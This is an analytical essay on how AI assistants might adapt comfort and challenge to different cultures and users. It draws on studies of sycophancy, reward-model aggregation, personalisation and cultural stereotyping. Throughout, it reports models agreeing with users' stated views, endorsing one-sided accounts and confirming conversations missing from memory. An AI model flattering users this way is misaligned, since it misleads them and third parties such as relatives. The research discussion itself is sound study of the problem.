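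People's approval is a weak reason to relax the standard. In one test of opinions, Naveed and Fain found that an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for a version instructed to put accuracy first. But people were less satisfied with the accurate version. Their lower satisfaction still matters, because an assistant can't correct someone who has stopped reading its answers. The accurate version also didn't help people write better emails, so its benefits are still partly assumed.

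*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a further problem with tailoring agreement to each user. It argues that pluralistic alignment can't succeed across a population if it fails in individual conversations. An assistant could learn from the views of many groups and still agree with whoever is typing, so that its replies would look diverse overall even though each user heard only their own opinion.

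### The case against one level

The cortisol experiment suggests that the wrong kind of help can do harm, in this case to Asian and Asian American students who wrote letters asking for support. If blunt replies affect some users similarly, a level of agreement and challenge that suits most people could hurt a minority who never chose it. The experiment didn't test disagreement, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason to run tests and to be careful with distressed users in the meantime.

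A stronger objection is that any single default reflects the habits of some group. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models trained mainly on English tend towards Anglophone directness. For example, leading models fell more than 40 per cent short of native speakers in situations that call for taarof, the Persian etiquette in which someone may refuse an offer out of politeness and expect the other person to insist.

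Defaults may favour certain values too. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when their parents need care. The prompts covered users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's answers to the World Values Survey implied. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85). Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than the survey implied.

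The size of these gaps is unreliable. To compare the advice with the survey, Jeripity Venkata converted each country's average answers to the same five-point scale, and Japan scored exactly 5.00 on both divorce and religion. Since no reply can score above 5, the advice to Japanese users could not score as more individualist than the survey answers on the four dilemmas matched to those questions. Some matches are also loose. For example, the comparison uses attitudes to divorce to represent views on arranged marriage.

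The advice scores are more informative on their own. When a user wrote in English and added "I am from India", the replies averaged 3.05, compared with 4.40 when the user said they were from Germany. So the models seem to change their advice as well as their wording when a user names a country. However, the scoring models also had the user's country as input, which may have biased them toward rating advice for Indians as more collectivist.

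A separate default for each country would still impose the norms of whoever chose it. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a model that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the United Arab Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Some users there might find that more intrusive than a foreign company's default.

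### A simple model of the loss

These arguments don't show how much people lose when everyone gets the same setting. To estimate this, suppose that challenge runs from 0 to 10, that each person has a best level, and that their loss is the squared distance between that level and the assistant's setting. A setting two points from a person's best level then causes four times the loss of a setting one point away.

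Let the average best level be 5, with a variance of 4. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) If everyone gets the same setting *s*, the average loss is:

4 + (*s* − 5)²

The best single setting is therefore 5, with a loss of 4.0. Raising it to 6 would increase the loss to 5.0.

The gain from giving each society its own setting depends on how much of the variance lies between societies. For relational mobility, the share was about 9 per cent. Nobody has measured it for challenge, so I use that figure only as an illustration. Setting the assistant to each society's mean would then remove 9 per cent of the loss of 4, or 0.36, leaving 3.64.

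Local settings bring a larger gain than this small average in unusual societies. With 9 per cent of the variance between societies, their means have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. In a society two standard deviations from the overall mean, the average loss is 5.08 under the global setting, about 40 per cent more than under the society's own setting. If 30 per cent of the variance lay between societies, local settings would reduce the average loss across all societies to 2.8.

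Estimating what each person needs works better than using one setting per society whenever the estimate's mean squared error is below 3.64, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.9 points. That accuracy is easy to reach on a ten-point scale, but a guess based on a single remark could still fall short. The table shows the result if such a guess has a mean squared error of 4 and its errors are unrelated to people's true levels.

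| Setting | Average loss |
|---|---|
| One setting for everyone | 4.00 |
| One setting per society | 3.64 |
| The personal guess alone | 4.00 |
| Halfway between the guess and the overall mean | 2.00 |

Using the guess alone is no better than ignoring the person and using the mean. Going halfway between the two works because it halves both the error in the guess and the person's distance from the mean. Halving a distance divides its square by four, so the loss is 4/4 + 4/4 = 2.

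The same person may also want frank criticism of a job application but only comfort after a funeral. If half the total variance comes from such differences between occasions, a setting based on perfect knowledge of each person's average still has a loss of 2.0. Asking what the user wants this time could reduce the loss further. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls the evidence for fitting models to individual users mixed, so these figures represent possible gains rather than what current methods achieve.

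So far, too much challenge has cost the same as too little. Now suppose that half of users have a best level of 3 and half have a best level of 7, which gives the same mean and variance as before. If too little challenge costs three times as much as too much, the best single setting rises from 5 to 6:

- At 5, the first group loses 4 and the second loses 3 × 4 = 12, an average of 8.
- At 6, the first group loses 9 and the second loses 3 × 1 = 3, an average of 6.

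If best levels follow a bell curve instead, the same weighting moves the setting to about 5.9. If too much challenge is the worse mistake, the setting moves down by the same amount.

Whether too little or too much challenge is worse depends on the situation. Too little is probably worse when a user is about to cut off their sister, and too much when a user has just lost a parent. Considering the sister's interests as well as the user's may also justify more challenge. If considering people like her raised the best level of challenge by one point for every user, every setting should rise by one point, but the case for separate settings would be just as strong.

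The model's main weakness is that it puts everything on one scale. Moving from 5 to 7 could mean raising more objections or raising the same objection more bluntly. The arguments for one standard for everyone apply only to raising more objections.

### What makes a level best

The model also assumes there is a best level but includes no criterion for what makes it best. The best level could be the one people prefer at the time, the one they would endorse on reflection, or the one that improves their lives.

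Immediate preferences are easy to collect, but preference training already relies on them and can make assistants sycophantic. Competition might help, since people can switch to an assistant that suits them better. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, competing providers that personalise their models give every user the benefits of a fully aligned model, even if no provider is aligned with any user. But the proof assumes a market in equilibrium where users choose well for themselves. If people choose whichever assistant is most pleasant, competition could make every assistant more agreeable.

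People seem to want honesty from AI when they reflect on it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected of AI. The participants who rated the accurate assistant poorly may have valued truthfulness too but failed to live up to that ideal in their ratings. Or they may have disliked only the assistant's bluntness, in which case their ratings don't conflict with the ideal.

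Benefit matters most but is the hardest to measure. An apology may mean that a quarrel is ending, but some people apologise too readily and would be better off standing firm. People also disagree about what a better life is. One person may want peace in the family, while another wants to stop giving in to keep the peace. A developer that favours one of these goals imposes its own view of how to live.

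It seems reasonable to use different tests for an assistant's manner and its judgement. People's considered wishes should usually decide the manner, because a bad choice mostly affects them and they can change it. Their wishes are a weaker reason for the assistant to leave out an objection, since they can't weigh an objection they have never heard, and leaving it out may harm someone else.

### OpenAI's published rules

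OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes close to this division. Each of its rules has a level of authority that determines what can override it. The table shows some of the rules in the October 2025 version.

| Rules | Level | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold fairness; respect real-world ties | Root | Nothing a developer or user writes |
| Do not lie; don't be sycophantic; assume an objective point of view | User | An explicit instruction, such as one from the user |
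| Be clear and direct; be warm | Guideline | Context, such as the user's own tone |

An assistant may empathise with the reasons for a user's view, but the rule against sycophancy forbids it to change its stance just to agree. The honesty rule forbids white lies, so if a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the assistant must not promise that she will. The honesty rule also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, so in the family quarrel the assistant would usually have to raise a serious objection.

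OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies a similar division to versions for different countries. Localisation may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. It also calls for AI that reflects local "cultural norms and values", which goes beyond tone, but gives no rule for cases where a local value determines whether the user behaved well. On moral questions, the *Model Spec* tells the assistant to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, except on fundamental human rights violations.

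OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction so that the user can see that something has changed. But this doesn't protect people's considered wishes very well. Suppose a user asks for frank advice, gets upset, and then tells the assistant to just take their side. The assistant would apparently have to comply, because later instructions replace earlier ones from the same person and users can override the rule against sycophancy. The root-level rule on real-world ties gives some protection to people close to the user, such as a sister, because it forbids the assistant from undermining the user's relationships through its own relationship with the user.

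That root-level rule also has an example that favours a particular manner. A user asks whether to break up with someone. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you", while a reply beginning "Honestly? Yes" is a violation. The second reply has other faults, since it treats the question as proof that the relationship is over. But the approved reply resembles the autonomous advice that Americans favoured in the 2026 study of advice, whereas Indians mostly gave direct advice. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes a rule that allows more directness. The assistant would still advise rather than decide, but it would give a recommendation when a user asked for one and had provided enough context.

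OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* since October 2025, adding principles for teenagers in December 2025 and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth in their settings. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, which is consistent with the high sycophancy scores Klem and Peters found for ChatGPT.

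Anthropic also trains its Claude models on written principles. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the principles' emphasis on individual autonomy contributes to Claude's individualist advice. But GPT-5.4's advice was about as individualist (a gap of 0.92 points, compared with 0.89 for Claude), so Anthropic's principles are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Keeping the judgement and changing the manner

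This policy works fairly well in the family quarrel. If the assistant thinks the accusation was unfair, it can comfort the user first, ask what the sister does for their father, or say at once that the user should take it back. Each version should leave the user with the same understanding. Since readers often miss indirect corrections, a hint is enough only if people like the user recognise it as criticism. Otherwise, the user receives a different judgement, even if every sentence is true.

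It is also hard to change an assistant's manner without affecting its judgement. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) put 600 questions about personal and workplace problems to eight models. It compared advice the models wrote in another language, which was then translated into English, with advice they wrote in English when told to answer as a native speaker of that language.

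In one example, a user's boyfriend always says "I didn't mean to" when he gets feedback. The model's reply in Korean suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Its English reply, written under an instruction to answer as a native Korean speaker, told him to take responsibility. When the model had to choose a course of action, using Korean led to a less confrontational approach, while the native-speaker instruction led to confrontation. Across the study, that instruction shifted choices towards confrontation.

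Machine translation of the questions may explain some of the difference. Won and Hu also did not check which advice was closer to what real speakers would give. Still, a developer that asks for a more Korean manner could unintentionally change the advice.

Duty to parents is a harder case because people disagree about the judgement itself, and no choice of wording can reconcile their views. Suppose the sister is the eldest child and has taken a job abroad. Some families would think she had broken a serious duty and that the accusation was fair, while others would think she was free to go.

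An assistant's usual answer isn't neutral here either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that people's moral judgements shift a lot when a case involves duties to someone close, such as breaking a law for a parent instead of a stranger. Many models' judgements shifted less or inconsistently. People may be wrong to favour their families so strongly, but giving family ties less weight is also a moral position. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) cautions against pushing models towards a single answer in such cases, because this could suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture.

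The assistant could instead separate the disputed duty from the facts. For example, it might say, "If your family expects the eldest to stay, I can see why you feel let down. But she sends money every month, so it isn't true that she leaves everything to the rest of you." The second sentence is true whether or not the user accepts the duty in the first. If the user wants a recommendation, the assistant can first ask which expectations they accept.

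This approach is not enough when a norm could lead to serious harm. In another of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a doctor recommends therapy for someone with severe anxiety, but the family considers therapy shameful and says the problem isn't real. The threat of shame may be a good reason to see a therapist discreetly, but it doesn't affect whether the person is ill, and an assistant should say so plainly in any country.

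Some people also reject the norms of their own society. In a third dilemma, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to leave her job after six months of marriage. In a country where most people agree with the families, an assistant that follows the majority view only repeats what she has already heard at home. If it assumes that she wants to defy her family, it may also be wrong, because she might want to keep both her job and good relations with them. Her statement that she doesn't want to give up her career is better evidence of her values than her nationality is.

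Manner also varies within a country. In the 2026 study of advice, some Indians were not direct and some Americans were. A country's usual style is a reasonable first guess when an assistant knows nothing else about the user, but the assistant should drop it as soon as the user shows a different preference. People who disagree with their families may be reluctant to say so, even to an assistant. If the assistant mentions more than one view of what a daughter or sister owes her family, they can take up the unpopular one without having to raise it themselves.

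## Training and steering an assistant for people who want different support

An assistant can adapt to a user who dislikes their country's usual style only if it can reply in other styles and learn which one the user wants. Ordinary preference training makes this harder because it combines everyone's choices into one score per reply, ignoring who made them. Researchers have collected more varied data, trained models for individual users and tested whether a user's country or language reliably predicts their preferences. The measured gains are mostly small, and some of these methods make assistants more sycophantic.

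### How pooled training overrides a minority

Developers often use people's choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each possible reply a score. They then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores, *a* and *b*:

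P(A over B) = exp(*a*) ÷ [exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(*b* − *a*)]

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a reply that comforts the user after the quarrel with the sister, and 40 per cent prefer one that challenges the accusation. To fit these choices, exp(*a* − *b*) must equal 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, so the gap between the scores, *a* − *b*, is about 0.41. An assistant that maximises the score will comfort everyone. If 90 per cent had preferred comfort, the gap would be 2.20, but the assistant would behave the same.

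In practice, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, so its replies keep some variety. But this process doesn't match replies that challenge the user to the users who want them. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that training can narrow a model's behaviour even when the reward model supports a broader range of replies.

The gap of 0.41 also doesn't show why the raters disagreed. There could be two groups with settled tastes, or everyone could want comfort on some days and challenge on others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from mostly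 well-off customers. These customers have little use for information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, a reward model of this kind ranks replies by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The result can depend on options that hardly anyone wants. Suppose raters also see a third reply, a lecture on communication in families:

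- 60 per cent rank comfort first, challenge second and the lecture last.
- 40 per cent rank challenge first, the lecture second and comfort last.

If every pair comes up equally often, comfort wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. Challenge wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with comfort and all of its comparisons with the lecture, so it averages 70 per cent. The assistant now challenges everyone, although most raters still prefer comfort. Raters can also exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the smaller group really preferred comfort to the lecture, honest answers would have raised comfort's average to 80 per cent, and the assistant would have comforted everyone instead.

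Choices between replies also don't show how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Suppose 60 per cent of people would rate comfort 6 out of 10 and challenge 5, while the other 40 per cent would rate them 2 and 9. People would choose comfort in 60 per cent of comparisons, even though its average rating is 4.4 and challenge's is 6.6. A model fitted to the ratings would recover these averages but still give everyone the same reply.

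Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. In their experiments, this revealed conflicts in data that combined the goals of being helpful and avoiding harm. For the quarrel, a developer could tell from a wide range that people disagree about comfort, but not who wants it.

### Three forms of pluralism

If one reply can't suit everyone, a developer has to decide what serving different people would mean. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of pluralism:

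- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model can faithfully reflect a chosen value, perspective or group.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

In the quarrel, an Overton pluralistic reply might explain why some people would apologise first, others would wait for the sister to call, and others would ask an aunt to mediate. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to write such replies. This kind of reply could help a user who is calmly weighing what to do, but a user who is crying over the sister's silence may not want a survey of opinions, and one who asks "Was I unfair?" may find the reply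 evasive.

Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen range of answers creates false balance. In the quarrel, the assistant could present a false claim about what the sister does as one side of a debate. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models struggle to do this.

Steering fits personal support better. A user could ask for frank criticism, or ask how a family that expects the eldest to stay would see the quarrel. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural adaptation and personalisation as steering. The two can conflict, because steering towards "Korean" values may take the assistant further from what a particular Korean user wants. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can stereotype people. Even accurate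 steering can be a problem, because an assistant that faithfully reflects the view "my sister is selfish" is just agreeing with the user.

Matching a population's answers is useful for simulating a survey, but it serves individuals badly. Suppose an assistant comforts a random 60 per cent of users and challenges the rest, to match the raters' preferences. Of the users who want comfort, 60 per cent get it, and of those who want challenge, 40 per cent do. Overall, 52 per cent get what they want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), fewer than the 60 per cent who would if the assistant comforted everyone. The random method gives some of the minority the challenge they want, but the same person might get different treatment from one day to the next for no reason.

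### Data that record disagreement

To steer an assistant towards what different people want, developers need data that record each person's preferences separately. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described how they wanted AI to behave and then rated replies from 21 models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The US and UK samples resembled the census, but participants overall were disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking.

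Varied raters aren't enough if they all choose between similar replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, raters' choices can't reveal this difference.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between replies that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. Preferences varied widely within every country. Nearly all of the 21 models tested tended to favour the same values, and the models' English replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

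When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15 per cent of these sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on ordinary replies barely shifted towards the chosen values, but those fine-tuned on the more varied replies beat the original models in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Another AI model judged these comparisons, so they show that training can instil the values, not that users were happier.

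Zhang and colleagues then used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The typical participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so researchers have much more data on each person.

The same approach could work for comfort and challenge. If all four replies about the quarrel sympathise and none questions the accusation, people who want frankness have no way to show it. However, Community Alignment includes no East Asian country, and its replies vary by general values rather than by kind of support. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) collected 731 real requests for emotional support in six languages, and these could be a better starting point.

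How researchers collect preferences also affects how strongly the data favour agreeable replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three datasets and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable replies. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8 per cent. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent.

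The difference was larger when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. In those cases, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. This weakens the idea that people always reward flattery, though they may still do so in a quarrel like the one with the sister. The researchers did not train models on the data, so they could not show how much sycophancy such preferences produce.

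### Models fitted to individuals

With enough data on one person, a developer can build a reward model for them alone. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several ways to use one. The developer could train a separate assistant for each user, which is expensive, or use the personal scores to guide a shared assistant as it writes. More simply, the shared assistant could write several replies and send the one with the highest personal score. This only works if the replies differ. If they all offer comfort, there is no reply that challenges the user to select.

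Reward models still predict individual tastes poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on pairs of replies that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and leading reward models did poorly. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains over the previous best method of 2.77 per cent with a smaller model and 1.99 per cent with a larger one, on data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. One obstacle is the small amount of data available for each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which aims to learn a new user's tastes from a few examples, had an average of six conversations for each of 1,287 PRISM participants.

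A better predictor may still make little difference to users. Two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) returned to 530 of its participants, in 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic version of Llama, one had extra training on everyone's pooled preferences, one had learned from both the pool and the participant's own past ratings, and one was a generic model given a written description of the participant. The table shows how often participants liked each model's opening reply best, and how they rated its full conversations compared with the generic Llama's.

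| Model | Best opening reply | Difference in rating (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic with a written description | 17.7% | −3.61 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on the pool. Learning from the individual added only 1.46 points. The results were similar when participants discussed their emotional wellbeing, which the training did not cover. The written description seems to have done badly largely because it led to shorter replies, and people tended to prefer longer ones.

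The extra training may also have improved ratings partly by increasing sycophancy, which a developer might want to reduce. An AI judge scored both models with extra training 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points higher on trying to form a relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations even when length and other traits were equal.

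These results come from a small model and from ratings that participants had given two years earlier, typically in about six conversations each. A current assistant with months of conversations might do better, but researchers should be careful about using simulated users to test that. When GPT-4o played the participants and read their actual conversations, it picked the same favourite model as they had 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 68.8 per cent of the time.

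### Asking, settings and clues in the conversation

The simplest way to learn what someone wants is to ask, "Would you like comfort, practical help or an honest opinion?" This works even if the user's wishes have changed since last week. But the question is itself part of explicit support, so it would not suit a user who wanted only a rota for hospital visits.

It would be better to ask that user about the task. The assistant could write the rota and then offer to shorten it or add notes for relatives. The user could still talk about the sister, but wouldn't have to decline an invitation to do so.

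People can choose settings in advance, so the assistant doesn't have to ask at a painful moment what support they want. Their general preferences also seem fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But what people want also depends on the occasion, so a user's current request should override any setting.

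A setting meant to change an assistant's manner can also change its judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Chi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer about 3,000 Reddit posts as a close friend or as a therapist. Both roles made it more soothing than its default, but as a friend it agreed more with the writer's view of events and offered fewer alternative readings, while as a therapist it did the opposite. A user who picks a "friend" setting for its warmth might therefore also get a more one-sided view of the sister.

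An assistant can also look for clues in how the user writes. Chi and colleagues compared posts by 14,040 people who had written in both venting and advice forums. The same people used more all-or-nothing language and expressed more distress when venting, and were more tentative when seeking advice. These clues are useful but easy to read too much into, because someone who writes "she never helps" may be venting and still want to know what to do. GPT-5.6 gave more comfort in reply to venting, which seems appropriate, but it also agreed more with the writer's account.

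Feedback on past replies has a similar weakness. When clinically trained raters agreed that a reply had endorsed the writer's view, ordinary raters noticed the endorsement only 60 per cent of the time. They also rated the friend and therapist replies as similarly helpful. A thumbs-up may therefore show that the user welcomed the comfort, but it is poor evidence that they wanted their account of the quarrel endorsed.

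Under the loss model, a single clue should shift the assistant's manner only partway. If a user says "thanks, that was clear", the assistant might leave out a sentence of sympathy next time, but it shouldn't conclude that they dislike comfort.

### Guessing from language or country

The evidence is weak for skipping the questions and adapting replies to the user's language or nationality instead. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They compared four approaches: using the language alone, stating the user's country, asking the model to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer.

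The models' ordinary English replies were about 0.31 to 0.37 away from the survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each approach reduced that distance. A negative number means that the distance grew.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
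| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly worse. Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country closed only about 2 per cent of the gap, while asking it for a prediction closed about a fifth. GPT-5.4 evidently has information about other countries' values that it doesn't use when a user only mentions their country. That may be the right behaviour, since a user who mentions being from Egypt isn't asking for the average Egyptian's opinion.

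Other tests also give uneven results. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) improved the average match with survey answers by automatically refining the instructions, but some countries remained difficult to match, and the tests covered only short answers in English. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), asking models to take on a national persona improved the match slightly for India and the United States but tended to worsen it for the United Kingdom and South Africa. The models also matched people's judgements about norms better than their personal choices. This is a particular problem for support, because knowing what people in a country approve of isn't enough to tell what kind of support one person wants at a given moment.

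Replying in a user's language doesn't guarantee a suitable emotional tone. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which covers the United States, Mexico and Chile, found that models may match Latin American norms of emotional expression less well in Spanish than in English. Won and Hu found that telling a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language added friendly words but made the advice less concrete and less attentive to other people's feelings.

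A profile can make a model's predictions more accurate on average by leading it to stereotype people. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models profiles of 1,000 real survey respondents, with details such as age, education, continent and immigration status. The profiles made five of the models better at predicting people's values, but often by moving people towards the middle of their group. In 80.8 per cent of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. When the researchers used another group member's answers instead of GPT-5.1's, the figure was about 50 per cent.

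Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced this figure to 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.1. But an answer can be far from the group's average and still be wrong for the individual, and the model's predictions were slightly less accurate with the conversation than with no information about the person. Most of the conversations were artificial and about careers or investments, so they may have revealed little about the values in the survey.

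An assistant may stereotype people who never mention their nationality. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models made cultural assumptions from names, especially names associated with Korea, India and Russia. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit descriptions as clues to a user's background, and found that they led to different conclusions about how models treat the same group. A test using only names could therefore miss stereotyping that appears when users describe themselves.

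Telling the model not to stereotype isn't reliable. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions to ignore demographics occasionally increased stereotyping. Suppressing the related signal inside the model worked at least as well as these instructions, but only a developer with access to the model's internals can do that.

### Bilingual people and migrants

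Country and language are especially poor guides for people who belong to more than one place. A woman whose parents moved from Seoul to Chicago might talk to her father in Korean and argue with her sister in English. The immigrants in the research by Taylor and colleagues had mostly grown up in the United States. *Expressing Social Emotions* lists generation and migration status among the differences within countries its comparison could not capture.

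A bilingual user may also mix languages in one message. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) tests whether models choose a suitable reply language for people who combine English with Korean or Chinese. It assumes that people with limited or working knowledge of their second language can follow short expressions in it but would rather read a long explanation in their first. For people fluent in both, the preferred reply matches the mix of languages in their message. The test also includes culturally specific words that lose part of their meaning in translation.

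This rule makes sense for comprehension, but it doesn't settle which language suits a painful subject. Someone whose family speaks Korean might write about the quarrel in English because it gives them some distance. An assistant that switched to Korean to seem closer would make the conversation harder for them.

People may also come to an assistant to get away from the norms around them. In interviews for *The Typing Cure* (2024), people who had used chatbots for mental health support said the recommendations often felt like translations of stereotypically American advice. They found this unhelpful in moments of need, but sometimes helpful when the problem carried a stigma in their own culture. A chatbot that matched their culture more closely might have reproduced the stigma.

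### Profiles, privacy and sycophancy

Personalisation requires information that people may not want a company to keep. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues preferred methods that relied on information they had deliberately provided. Average acceptability on a 100-point scale was 74.2 for active methods, such as stating preferences or rating replies, and 52.5 for passive ones, such as inferring preferences from demographics or past chats. Participants were least comfortable with methods that used psychological traits and bodily responses.

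An assistant can often serve a user without storing why they want something. The note "prefers short, direct replies" reveals much less than "is Korean and avoids conflict with her sister", and it's more likely to be true. If the user shares a computer with their family, the longer note could expose the problem they were trying to keep private. Users should at least be able to read and delete such notes.

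A profile can also make an assistant agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from particular fictional users, written to invite agreement. They counted a reply as a failure if it went along with a claim that called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised failures by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the added text alone doesn't explain the rise.

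These figures show that a profile meant to improve an assistant's manner can affect its judgement. They don't measure how often such agreement happens in ordinary use, because the messages were designed to provoke it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored profiles to more agreement, though not in every model, and suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes another failure, in which an assistant confirms a past conversation that its memory doesn't contain.

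Rules about good support can have the same effect. Developers increasingly train models with an AI judge that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a model write criteria for them. The request didn't mention agreement, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

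The researchers then trained a small model on each set of criteria and on a reversed version. The models trained to emphasise the values failed in 39.88 per cent of cases on average, compared with 36.93 per cent for the reversed versions. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 percentage points. Among 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value raised the failure rate for some and lowered it for others. A developer who read that East Asians value harmony and turned this into a rule for an AI judge could therefore end up with an assistant that is less willing to correct users, regardless of what those users want.

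One possible safeguard is for the assistant to decide what it thinks of the accusation without seeing the user's preferences about tone, and then use those preferences only to word the reply. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose leaving profiles out of tasks that call for correction. The assistant would still need relevant facts about the user, such as who pays for the father's medicine. The final wording would also need checking, because a rewrite can make an objection hard to notice.

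### A worked conversation

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks, in English, for help with a message to her *eonni*, the Korean word a woman uses for an older sister. She says they haven't spoken since she accused her sister of leaving all of their father's care to everyone else. She hasn't chosen any settings. The assistant can tell from the word that the sister is older, but not what the user thinks an older sister owes her family or whether the user prefers hints to plain speech.

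The assistant answers in English and keeps the Korean word. It drafts, "Eonni, I'd like us to plan Dad's appointments together. Could we talk on Sunday?" and offers to make the message warmer or more direct. It doesn't comment on her feelings, because she asked only for a message. She can respond to the offer without discussing them.

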